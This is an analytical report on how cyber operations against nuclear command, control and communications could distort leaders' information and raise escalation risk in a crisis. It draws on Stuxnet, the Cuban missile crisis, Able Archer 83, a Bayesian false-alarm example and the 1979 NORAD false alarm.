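# Cyber operations against nuclear command and control in a crisis

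## Nuclear command and control and what a cyber operation can do to it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn leaders of attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states has some version of it. A state with warheads and missiles but no NC3 would deter few opponents, if any, because an attacker could hope to destroy the weapons before the state detected the attack and ordered a response. Much of NC3 runs on computers, and more of it soon will. A rival can therefore try to break into it, to collect information in peacetime and perhaps to block warnings or orders in a crisis. Leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to decide, and nearly everything they learn about an attack reaches them through these networks.

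The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of 250 separate systems within it, on the ground, in the air and in space.

### One warning, from satellite to submarine

Suppose Russia fires missiles at the United States. The first stage is *sensing*. American infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch, and then large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which watch the short routes over the pole, detect the missiles themselves. These satellites and radars, with the centres that process their reports, make up the early-warning system.

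*Assessment* comes next. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, operators combine the sensor data with intelligence and check the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. To guard against false alarms, the chapter calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

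If the warning still looks real, officers open an emergency conference with the President, the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the main commanders. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, describes an escalating series of these conferences. Participants assess the warning data in the early ones, coordinate a response in later ones, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Each conference follows a script so that tired and frightened people do not skip a check.

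The *decision* belongs to the President alone. Advisers can give their views, but the Congressional Research Service explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide who stays close to the President carries a briefcase, the "football", with prepared war plans. The President can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up another. There may well not be time, because a missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that. The earlier stages and the launch itself use up some of those minutes, and some analysts think the President would have fewer than ten to hear the briefing, choose and give the order.

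To turn the choice into an *authenticated order*, the President first proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Officers then write an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once: ordinary military radio, satellites that can withstand jamming and nuclear effects, and relay aircraft.

*Execution* varies with the weapon. The crew of a silo-based missile compares the message with sealed codes it already holds, and two people must independently confirm the order and act on it. A submarine crew makes similar checks but has more difficulty receiving messages, because surfacing to listen would give up the concealment that protects the submarine. The Navy therefore transmits at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after launch.

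The last stage is the *report back*, which popular accounts usually leave out. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists units' ability to return status reports, as well as receive instructions, among the basic parts of NC3. Commanders need to know which forces have survived, which have fired and which did not receive their instructions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that one purpose of NC3 is to know "when to stop" (quoted in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). A government that had lost the return link could order a ceasefire but not find out whether its own forces had received the order.

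The Department of Defense divides this work into five functions. *Situation monitoring* covers the sensing and the assessment. *Planning* prepares the options, some years ahead and some during the crisis. *Decision making* includes the conference and the President's choice. *Force direction* is sending orders to the units that carry them out. *Force management* is running scattered forces before, during and after a crisis, and commanders need those reports back to do it.

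The equipment also has two layers. Day-to-day systems handle routine business, much of it conventional. A "thin line" of tougher connections links the President, the Secretary of Defense and designated commanders, and it has to hold under any attack. If an intruder damaged only the day-to-day layer, the President could still order retaliation. But early crisis decisions about alerts, messages to the other side and the meaning of strange signals presumably depend a good deal on the day-to-day layer, which is more exposed.

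### Always and never

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, which specialists call positive control, and that they never work otherwise, which is called negative control. The United States quantifies part of positive control. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) discusses an instruction in which Strategic Command defines the reliability of its command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out.

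These two demands conflict. As Lindsay puts it, weapons ready to fire at a moment's notice are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons behind many safeguards are more likely to be destroyed or disabled before anyone can use them. If a crew that has lost contact with its superiors needs a code from them to fire, an enemy can disarm it by destroying the headquarters. But if the crew can fire without a code, "never" depends on the judgement of a few isolated people.

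States settle this differently, even for similar weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States expanded its use of permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming without the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to cause delay. British prime ministers write letters to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case all communication is lost. There is no public evidence that American captains carry anything similar.

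A cyber operation can upset a state's balance between ensuring that nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered and ensuring that they are never used without authorization. Cutting the links to a missile field directly threatens the first goal. The victim's response may then weaken the second, for instance if its leaders delegate launch authority in advance because they expect to lose contact. A government that worries more about forged orders can add another check, but every check also delays genuine orders.

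### What an intruder can do

People worried about outsiders breaking into military computers before the public internet existed. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a third world war. President Reagan saw the film and, according to Hays, pressed his advisers on whether American nuclear systems had such weaknesses. In September 1984 he signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a presidential order on protecting the government's computers and communications from outsiders. Lindsay says only that the film "allegedly" prompted Reagan's first order on the subject, and the directive dealt with government systems in general, so there is reason to doubt that the film changed nuclear policy.

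An outside intruder launching a missile, as in the film, is the least likely danger. The intruder would have to get past the encryption of the order, the sealed codes, the two-person rule and often an electronic lock in the weapon. It would be much easier to corrupt the information people use or disrupt the lines they speak over.

*Cyber espionage* means entering a computer system to collect information without damaging it, whereas a *cyberattack* damages a system, blocks its use or alters its data. Both usually depend on a *vulnerability*, which is a weakness in the system, and an *exploit*, which is a tool that takes advantage of that weakness.

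Computer security specialists also distinguish harms by what the owner loses. A loss of *confidentiality* means someone has read what they should not have. For example, an intruder might copy status reports and learn which missile units are ready to fire. A loss of *integrity* means the data are wrong. Altered warning data might show missiles that do not exist or hide real ones. A loss of *availability* means the system does not work when its users need it, as when a missile crew's link to headquarters goes dead. Espionage harms confidentiality alone, while a cyberattack harms integrity or availability.

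An intruder needs much the same access for either purpose, and a defender who finds an intruder inside a warning network may be unable to tell which purpose the intruder has.

Of these harms, corrupted data is probably the worst in a crisis, because it may look exactly like true data, whereas operators notice a dead line and can switch to another. The American requirement for two kinds of sensor helps, because an intruder would have to falsify both satellite and radar reports so that they agreed, which is much harder than falsifying one. The rule does less against an intruder who only wants the two to disagree.

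### Isolation and its limits

The Department of Defense judges that older NC3 equipment had "minimal vulnerability" to cyber operations because it had no connection to the global internet. This isolation removes the easiest way in and so keeps out most intruders.

An isolated network still takes in material from outside, because its hardware and software come from suppliers and staff must maintain, repair and update them. Lindsay therefore counts the whole chain of research, testing and procurement as something a nuclear state has to watch. The standard example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. No one could seal NC3 completely, even in principle, because its sensors must take in signals from the outside world and its messages must cross oceans, partly over commercial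 satellites, undersea cables and non-secure telephone lines. Hays adds the newer problem that malicious software and false signals can enter where old analogue equipment meets new digital components.

However, Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its target was a fuel enrichment plant. Lindsay expects an operational nuclear deterrent to be a harder target, and concludes that the states likely to try attacking one are mostly those that have their own nuclear weapons to fall back on if the operation fails. He wrote that in 2019, when skilled people had to do nearly all the preparation themselves.

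### What is public and what is secret

Nuclear systems are becoming less isolated. The Department of Defense expects cyber risks to "accelerate" as these systems move to internet protocols, the shared standards of modern networks. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising American NC3 from 2025 through 2034. The money goes to new infrared warning satellites, hardened communications satellites, a successor to the Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command centre, and new aircraft to relay orders to submarines. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) describes hardened underground links for the next land-based missile. Congress has also required a yearly assessment of NC3's resilience to cyber operations and a separate independent review of whether such operations could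 lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use.

Much less is public about Russia. Saltini and colleagues group it with the United States because both run vast Cold War systems that link hundreds of sites, and both must replace ageing parts without switching anything off, since even an hour's outage would leave a gap in deterrence. Upgrading is easier for China because its NC3 is simpler and has less old hardware, so its engineers can install current technology directly. It is hard to say whether this makes the system safer, because newer equipment is usually more digital. Outsiders rely heavily on the Pentagon's annual report for information about China. Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the nuclear part of the latest edition is thinner than before, which he attributes to a new format that concentrates on recent information.

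Even in the United States, the details that would settle most arguments are secret. Hays mentions several: the military's rules for certifying a system for nuclear use, how modern electronic locks work, and the procedures for passing authority to an officer in an airborne command post if the command centres on the ground stop working. The current public handbook contains less about how orders are transmitted than earlier editions did. Outside analysts can list the parts of NC3 with some confidence, but they cannot say which of them an opponent could break, so estimates of vulnerability, whether alarming or reassuring, are based on inference.

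### From a damaged network to nuclear use

This damage is dangerous because of what leaders might do next, not because it would itself kill many people. Describing that danger requires a few terms from nuclear strategy.

A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation after an attack. It requires surviving weapons and enough surviving NC3 to get orders to them. *Crisis stability* is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Leaders who doubt they could retaliate after an attack have a reason to launch first, so confidence in a second strike supports crisis stability.

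*Launch on warning* means launching after sensors report an attack but before it lands. It saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it depends on the sensors being right. The United States keeps this option alongside plans to fire after the first detonations or to wait out the whole attack, and it deliberately leaves opponents unsure which it would choose. China is acquiring the option too. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* describes what the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability. Satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre three to four minutes later. Corrupted warning data could therefore do more harm in Beijing than before China had such a system.

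The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* summarises critics' argument that the American policy makes miscalculation likely by giving one person only minutes to decide. Defenders reply that nothing compels a President to fire early, since submarines would survive. They are right that nothing compels it, but they assume the President still expects to be able to reach the submarines. A cyber operation against communications could remove that expectation.

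Strategists classify the ways a conflict can turn nuclear by what the people involved intended. *Deliberate escalation* is nuclear use chosen as strategy, as when a government losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping. *Inadvertent escalation* is nuclear use provoked by acts not meant to provoke it. One side might disable a communications satellite to hamper the other's tanks and ships, without realizing or remembering that the satellite also carries nuclear orders, and the other side might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. *Accidental escalation* is nuclear use that nobody decided on. Lindsay counts a launch as accidental if it results from a technical fault in the NC3 system or a fault in the intruder's own code.

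## What leaders need to know in a crisis and how cyber operations take it away

Whether a damaged network leads to nuclear use depends a good deal on what leaders still know, or think they know, during the crisis. Stephen Cimbala, a political scientist at Penn State Brandywine who has written about this problem since at least 2011, argues in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (2022) that cyber weapons used early in a crisis can make it harder for both governments to end it, including the one that used them.

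Managing a nuclear crisis takes good information and clear thinking. Leaders rely on computer networks to get that information and to carry out their decisions, and a cyber operation early in the crisis can disrupt both. The operation may therefore succeed technically and still leave the attacker worse off, facing a nuclear-armed opponent who understands less and has less control over its own forces.

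Cimbala argues that crisis management is cooperative as well as competitive. Each government wants to win the dispute, but both want to avoid a nuclear war, and neither can do that alone. Confusing the other side, which may greatly help a general in battle, is therefore no use to a president who needs the other side to recognise that he is offering a compromise.

The weakest premise is that a cyber operation would cause this confusion. Cimbala concedes in a note that cyber weapons are not necessarily easy to use effectively, and governments have backup links to prevent such confusion. The argument is better read as a claim about what would follow if an operation did confuse leaders. Cimbala makes the case by setting out four things leaders need to manage a crisis and describing how a cyber operation could damage each.

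### Clear communication

Each government has to convey how it sees the situation, and its message has to arrive intact, even if the two sides disagree or want incompatible things. Messages between each government's leaders and the commanders who carry out their decisions also have to be clear and arrive intact.

Suppose, to adapt Cimbala's example, that state A has planted malicious software in state B's military networks, and that during a crisis over an island the software begins to destroy and alter information. A hopes this will make it harder for B to organise an attack, and perhaps it does. But A is also trying to warn B that it will fight for the island. B's leaders receive a garbled warning and take it as a sign that A is about to give way, while A believes they have understood. B presses on and meets resistance it did not expect, which leaves both governments in a much more dangerous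 position than either chose.

Governments have more than one way to send a warning. In an earlier version of the argument, *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, Cimbala (2018) grants that partial communication has often been enough and that states also signal by assembling forces, which the other side can see. Even a perfect communication line does not guarantee understanding. Cimbala quotes the strategist Keith Payne, who points out that opponents often surprise us because we do not understand their values and goals. A cyber operation makes this old problem worse, and how much worse depends on how many communication routes it affects.

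Leaders may have fewer backup ways to communicate within their own government than with other governments. If the links to the field fail, they may not learn that a commander believes the situation is far more desperate than it is. The commander's mistake would matter most if leaders had authorized that commander in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

### Time

Leaders also need enough time, or at least must not escalate just because they wrongly believe it has run out. Cimbala gives the example of July 1914, when leaders in Berlin, St Petersburg and Vienna believed, partly because of their war plans, that only prompt mobilisation and attack could save them from decisive losses. Some of them later wanted to slow down, but the mobilisation timetables were too rigid.

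A cyber operation can shorten the time leaders have to decide. If the President has ten minutes and his staff spend five of them finding out whether a fault or an attack caused a screen to go blank, he has five left. It can also shorten the time leaders think they have. A government that discovers false information in part of its NC3 does not know how far the damage extends or what will fail next. It may conclude that it must act within the hour or lose its military options, even though its opponent did not intend to impose a deadline.

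Cimbala expects an "enormous" sense of panic at this point. He offers no direct evidence for it, and a cautious leader could just as well decide that this is the wrong time to do anything irreversible. The way militaries plan is a better reason for pessimism. America's Cold War nuclear war plan depended on exact arrival times and precise damage estimates. Losing even part of the network could have sent several weapons to one target, or some to friendly installations. Officers who knew this would have had reason to press for a decision while the plan still worked.

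A policy of launch on warning adds to the pressure on leaders. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command whom Cimbala quotes, argued that it makes them decide before successive estimates can "converge on reality". First reports in a crisis are often wrong, and later reports can correct them only if leaders have not yet decided. Blair also expected both false alarms and missed attacks to become more likely in a crisis.

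### A way out

Each side should be able to offer the other a way out that does not humiliate it. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy publicly promised not to attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from NATO allies' territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could then withdraw his missiles from Cuba having gained something in return. Kennedy and his advisers took some days to see that publicly humiliating Khrushchev would hurt the United States too, because he might lose interest in any settlement.

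To find such an exit, officials must ask unusual questions and get useful answers. Cimbala thinks that people working with corrupted networks would ask worse questions and get answers based on standard procedures. Even in quiet times, organisations tend to take the first option that meets their minimum requirements. In a crisis, with networks full of bad data, the search may narrow to what Cimbala calls "the few and desperate".

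Public pressure can narrow leaders' options further. A cyberattack that affects ordinary people may create overwhelming demand for a military response, even if it was the work of hackers who joined the conflict without orders. A government cannot offer to call off hackers it does not control, and it may not be able to call off even its own operation. Cimbala and Lowther point out in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age* that the wider effects of a cyberattack are often unknown, which makes it hard to reverse course.

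Espionage alone could presumably also block a negotiated settlement. Half of the 1962 bargain was Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles. If an intruder had copied that promise and published it during the talks, Kennedy might have had to deny it, and Khrushchev could no longer have relied on it.

### An accurate view of the other side

Finally, each side needs to know the other's capabilities and intentions, both of which can change within days. For example, a government that orders a military alert wants to convey both that it is ready if the other side attacks and that it will not attack first. An opponent who sees crews arming bombers may notice only the first message.

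Cimbala draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1989 that the only rational reason to start an all-out nuclear war would be to pre-empt the other side. If so, whether war starts depends largely on what each government thinks the other is about to do, and on what it thinks the other expects it to do. Two governments that both believe war is inevitable may start one for that reason alone.

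Suppose A's cyber operation removes part of what B knows about A's forces. B can still see A's most visible moves, such as the alert, but it may lose the quieter evidence that A is not preparing to attack, such as reports that most of A's submarines are still in port. B assumes the worst and raises its own alert. Officials in A who see this may not know that another part of their government carried out the operation, so B's alert looks unprovoked to them. If B then finds the intruder, it has to decide what the intrusion was for. A would find it hardest to explain away an operation meant to disable B's missiles before launch.

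### Missing, false and distrusted data

So far, this report has used "confusion" to mean several conditions. A leader may have no data, false data, or sound data they no longer trust, and each calls for a different response.

When staff face *missing data*, they can try another line, ask an ally, send an aircraft to look, or wait for repairs. The danger is that people may imagine an attack while they wait. If a radar stops reporting during a crisis, staff can't tell from the blank screen whether it has broken down or the enemy has disabled it to hide an attack.

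When an operation supplies *false data*, nobody knows to look for another source, so a safeguard has to be in place beforehand, such as the American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack.

Stuxnet, the attack on Natanz, is the best-known case of false data. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner analyzed the software and found two separate attack routines. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) says the earlier and more complex one was meant to damage centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. To do this, it interfered with the plant's protection system, which exists only to detect abnormal conditions and stop them from causing harm. Meanwhile, the control room's screens showed readings that suggested normal operation, and the automatic alarms received the same false values.

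Protection systems, like early-warning systems, almost never raise an alarm, and people take the absence of one to mean that nothing is wrong. At Iran's Natanz plant, deception was also easier because the centrifuges were so unreliable. The monitoring screens regularly showed some of them as grey dots, meaning shut off, among the green ones, so more grey dots would not have looked like sabotage. The journalist David Sanger said in interview remarks published by Harvard's Belfer Center that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing.

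Less is known about how well the deception worked than popular accounts suggest. Langner warns that outsiders do not know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause. The code shows only what its designers wanted the operators to see. The engineers at Natanz also had broken machines in front of them, which would eventually have revealed that the screens were wrong. But if a warning system falsely showed no incoming attack, the first physical evidence of the error might be the explosions.

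*Distrusted data* are complete and accurate, but the leader no longer believes them. The usual security categories don't cover this problem, because the system may be working perfectly. More data from the same system will not help. To trust the system again, the leader needs either confirmation from a source the intruder could not have reached or an investigation into what the intruder did. Investigations take days or weeks, and a nuclear crisis may not last that long.

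This third condition can outlast the intrusion that caused it. Technicians may find and remove malicious software, but they cannot prove that there is no more. Finding one intruder may even lower confidence, since the system looked just as healthy while the intruder was inside. A rumour or a boast from the other side might be enough to create distrust without any intrusion. Libicki (2012), in the RAND book *Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace*, writes that a crisis can arise from suspicions that a major cyberattack has taken place or fears that one soon might.

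A leader who doubts an alarm will probably wait, which is usually the safer mistake, but doubting an all-clear removes the evidence for waiting. This is roughly why Cimbala and Lowther consider deception the most dangerous thing a cyber operation can do to NC3, ahead of destruction. They fear that presidents who do not trust their information will lack the patience that leaders showed in the Cold War, and may prefer to strike before their networks get any worse. They present parts of this as certain, which is too strong for a forecast about a situation nobody has been in. The same chapter also suggests that if every nuclear power's networks are open to intrusion, the shared vulnerability may discourage all of them from acting too aggressively.

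### The thirteen days and the stray U-2

Cimbala acknowledged in 2018 that there had never been a crisis between states armed with both nuclear weapons and modern cyber weapons. The historical cases he relies on involved no cyber operations, so they can help show whether the four requirements matter, but not that a cyber operation would take them away. Stuxnet was a real cyberattack, but its target had no nuclear weapons and there was no nuclear crisis under way.

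The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that time matters. Kennedy and his advisers deliberated for thirteen days, and several advisers argued throughout for an air strike and an invasion. Cimbala, following the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, thinks Kennedy might well have chosen this course if he had had less time, or if he had not organised the discussion to bring out alternatives. This judgement is reasonable, but it is about something that did not happen.

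Secrecy provided part of that time. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and announced the discovery on 22 October, so his advisers could argue for six days without the public knowing or, as far as they could tell, the Soviet government. An intruder could have ended that secrecy by reading the White House's communications. Kennedy and his advisers also trusted the aerial photographs of the missiles. If they had spent the first week arguing over whether someone had tampered with the pictures, they would have had less time to look for a way to resolve the crisis.

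At the tensest point of the crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace. Both sides sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have taken the aircraft for a bomber, or for a last reconnaissance flight before an attack. Soviet leaders gave the United States the benefit of the doubt, and American fighters escorted the U-2 back to Alaska.

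Nobody has fully explained why the flight went ahead. It was on the schedule, and possibly no one senior thought to cancel it. Alexander George, a political scientist who specialised in crisis management, described the general problem in a passage that Cimbala quotes. A very large number of standing orders take effect as a crisis begins and intensifies, and leaders seldom know all of them, so they may fail to bring a critically important one into line with their strategy. A higher alert, for instance, may loosen the rules on when units can open fire, and the president who approved the alert may not know this. In 1962 leaders lacked such knowledge even though every network was working normally. A cyber operation could make a dangerous order harder to correct, because a leader who discovers it in time still has to reach the unit concerned.

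The U-2 case also shows that leaders can have accurate data and still not know what it means, a problem that the distinction between missing, false and distrusted data leaves out. Soviet radars correctly showed an American military aircraft, but Soviet leaders had to decide what its presence meant. Even perfect networks would not have solved that problem. As Cimbala and Lowther observe, Soviet leaders were confident that they could still command their nuclear forces, and this allowed them to hold back. If Soviet technicians had found an intruder in the air-defence network that same morning, the aircraft would have looked much more like the start of an attack.

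### Able Archer 83

Historians agree far less about the other Cold War case, Able Archer, an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The main part of the 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe. The exercise had also changed. A British report from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, mentions new message formats and a simulated rise from normal readiness to general alert.

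The Soviet reaction was unusual. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, reviewed the 1983 war scare, drawing on more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports the board's finding that Soviet forces had flown more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". By contrast, an American intelligence estimate in 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict.

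The historian Simon Miles rejects the story of a near miss. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he traces most of the evidence for it to the recollections of one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. The alarm supposedly came from Project RYaN, a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, but Miles finds that RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983. Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention the exercise, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, considered the shooting down of the airliner the most dangerous episode of the decade. Other sceptics include Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and Beatrice Heuser, and Miles notes that the scholars who have worked most with Eastern archives reject the story most firmly. He adds that American analysts' belief that the Soviets were afraid does not prove that they were.

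Some Soviet evidence supports the other side. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) indicate that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". In 2021 an official American history printed a memorandum by General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise. It described a Soviet air army's alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The State Department has since removed the memorandum from the history, and the National Security Archive republished it in 2025. According to another CIA report released to the Archive, the agency did not know how much of the war scare was real fear and how much parts of the Soviet security services had created or used for their own ends.

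Both accounts may be partly right. The leaders in Moscow probably never thought an attack was imminent, but some of their air units took alarming steps. If so, the danger depended largely on how NATO responded to those units, and it did not respond, because Perroots decided against raising the American alert. According to Jones and colleagues, the board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Washington had given its officers no guidance on what changes in Soviet military thinking might mean, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not report the grounding of Soviet aircraft until a week after it began. Two senior CIA officials later conceded that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences.

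This case is awkward for Cimbala's argument that good information keeps a crisis under control. The officer had poor information and did the safe thing, and a fuller picture of the Soviet alert might not have made him calmer. Still, nobody should rely on ignorance turning out so well. On the Soviet side, the case resembles the U-2 flight because the messages and aircraft were real and the question was whether the exercise was a cover for something else. Discovering an intruder in a command network that week would have given the Soviets one more reason to think it was.

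### When there is time to wait

In a passage that Cimbala quotes, Martin Libicki, who wrote the RAND book, says that crisis management has time to work when there is little pressure to respond quickly, a state can tolerate a temporary loss, and there are grounds for giving the other side some benefit of the doubt. A state's leaders may decide to bring matters to a head if delay weakens its position, it cannot accept even a temporary loss, and there is no disputing what happened, who did it and why.

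The Soviet handling of the U-2 passes this test easily. Waiting an hour had little downside, one aircraft could not do much harm, and a navigation error was a believable explanation.

A cyber operation against NC3 tends to make waiting more dangerous, because the damage may spread, and a temporary loss harder to accept, because the loss may be control of the nuclear forces. But it also leaves doubt about who did it and why, and on Libicki's account that doubt can be useful. A government that cannot tell whether its rival, a third country or a faulty update brought down a network has a reason to hold back. This is an argument against rushing to name a culprit in the first hours, even though uncertainty about the attacker usually counts as a danger of cyber conflict.

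How well a state can tolerate a temporary loss of warning or communications depends partly on its weapons. Cimbala sees at least one virtue in the huge arsenals of the Cold War, which held so many spare weapons and launchers that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. A state with a small force may fear losing all of it, and so be more inclined to strike first. But where a state keeps its weapons and how quickly it plans to launch them probably matter more than how many warheads it has. A government whose submarines can stay hidden for weeks and wait for orders can treat a lost connection as a fault until someone proves otherwise, while one that keeps its missiles in silos and plans to launch on warning has only minutes to find out the cause.

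## False alarms, missed attacks and confidence in warning

A government that receives a report of an attack, or loses part of its warning network, must decide how much to trust its warning data. That depends on how often the sensors err, how likely an attack seemed beforehand and whether an independent source agrees. A skilled intruder can corrupt the sensors' reports, and a crisis by itself makes an attack seem more likely.

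### Two errors that trade off

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a missed attack is a real one that the system fails to report. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes why engineers can't eliminate both. American satellites compared the heat they detected with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A satellite set to ignore every doubtful signal would also ignore some launches. The United States therefore kept its satellites sensitive and had people assess the results.

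In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless signals and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four cases in that period went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. By October 1980 nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, which brings in the President.

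How a state bases its weapons also affects how many false alarms it has to act on. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on its warning system to get them airborne in time. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that crews therefore had to prepare for take-off at any sign of missiles, even one that might later look unlikely.

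### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how an alarm should change a leader's estimate:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(attack) is the *prior*, the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors. The numbers below are illustrative, because the error rates of real warning systems are secret.

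Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 0.1%, and each of two sensors detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. In 100,000 such moments, an attack is under way in 100, and one sensor detects 95 of those. It also gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%, because attacks are so rare that even a good sensor's occasional false alarms far outnumber them.

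Suppose both sensors report an attack. Both detect about 90 of the 100 real attacks. If their errors are independent, they give a false alarm together only about 10 times, so the chance that the attack is real rises to about 90%. This is the reasoning behind the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree.

The result depends heavily on that independence. If there is a 1% chance that an intruder makes both sensors report an attack, there are about 999 more false double alarms, while the number of real ones stays at about 90. The chance that a double alarm is real drops from 90% to about 8%, slightly less than for an alarm from one uncompromised sensor. Adding sensors does not help if the intruder can reach those too. Even with sensors that made no errors of their own, the figure could not rise above about 9%.

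The same problem applies when the sensors are quiet. Two working sensors both miss only one attack in 400, so if both are quiet, the chance of an attack is about 3 in a million. But if an attacker would blind both sensors 30% of the time, both would stay quiet in about 30 of the 100 attacks. The chance of an attack when both are quiet would then be about 3 in 10,000, which is still small but more than a hundred times higher.

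The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the prior has risen tenfold.

| What the two sensors show | Chance of attack, prior 0.1% | Chance of attack, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet from the other sensor | 9% | 49% |
| Two alarms | 90% | 99% |
| Two alarms, with a 1% chance that an intruder causes both | 8% | 47% |
| One alarm, one sensor quiet | 0.5% | 5% |
| Both quiet | 3 in a million | 3 in 100,000 |
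| Both quiet, if an attacker would blind both 30% of the time | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

A single alarm is probably a fault on an ordinary day, but in a crisis the odds are close to even. Nobody has data for the prior probability of an attack, so two advisers could reason correctly from the same alarm and still disagree about what to do. The probabilities for what an intruder would do are also guesses. The 30% figure for blinding sensors is easier to believe than the figure for causing a false alarm, because a state planning a surprise attack has an obvious reason to blind its victim, whereas few governments would want a nuclear-armed rival to think it was under attack.

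### NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing got into the live warning display at NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), this warning, unlike earlier false ones, had every sign of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

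NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the doubt lasted less than six minutes. Brown's account to Carter, which the White House aide William Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), attributes this to the sensors sending some of their data straight to the other command posts as well as to NORAD. Officers at those posts noticed inconsistencies within sixty seconds. The radars were working normally and had detected none of the missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches.

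The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off anyway, as did the President's flying command post, without the President. NORAD's commander later admitted that the command could not reproduce the exact failure. The same publication links this alarm to a story that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. That link is doubtful because the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a very similar call to Colonel Odom on 3 October, after a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

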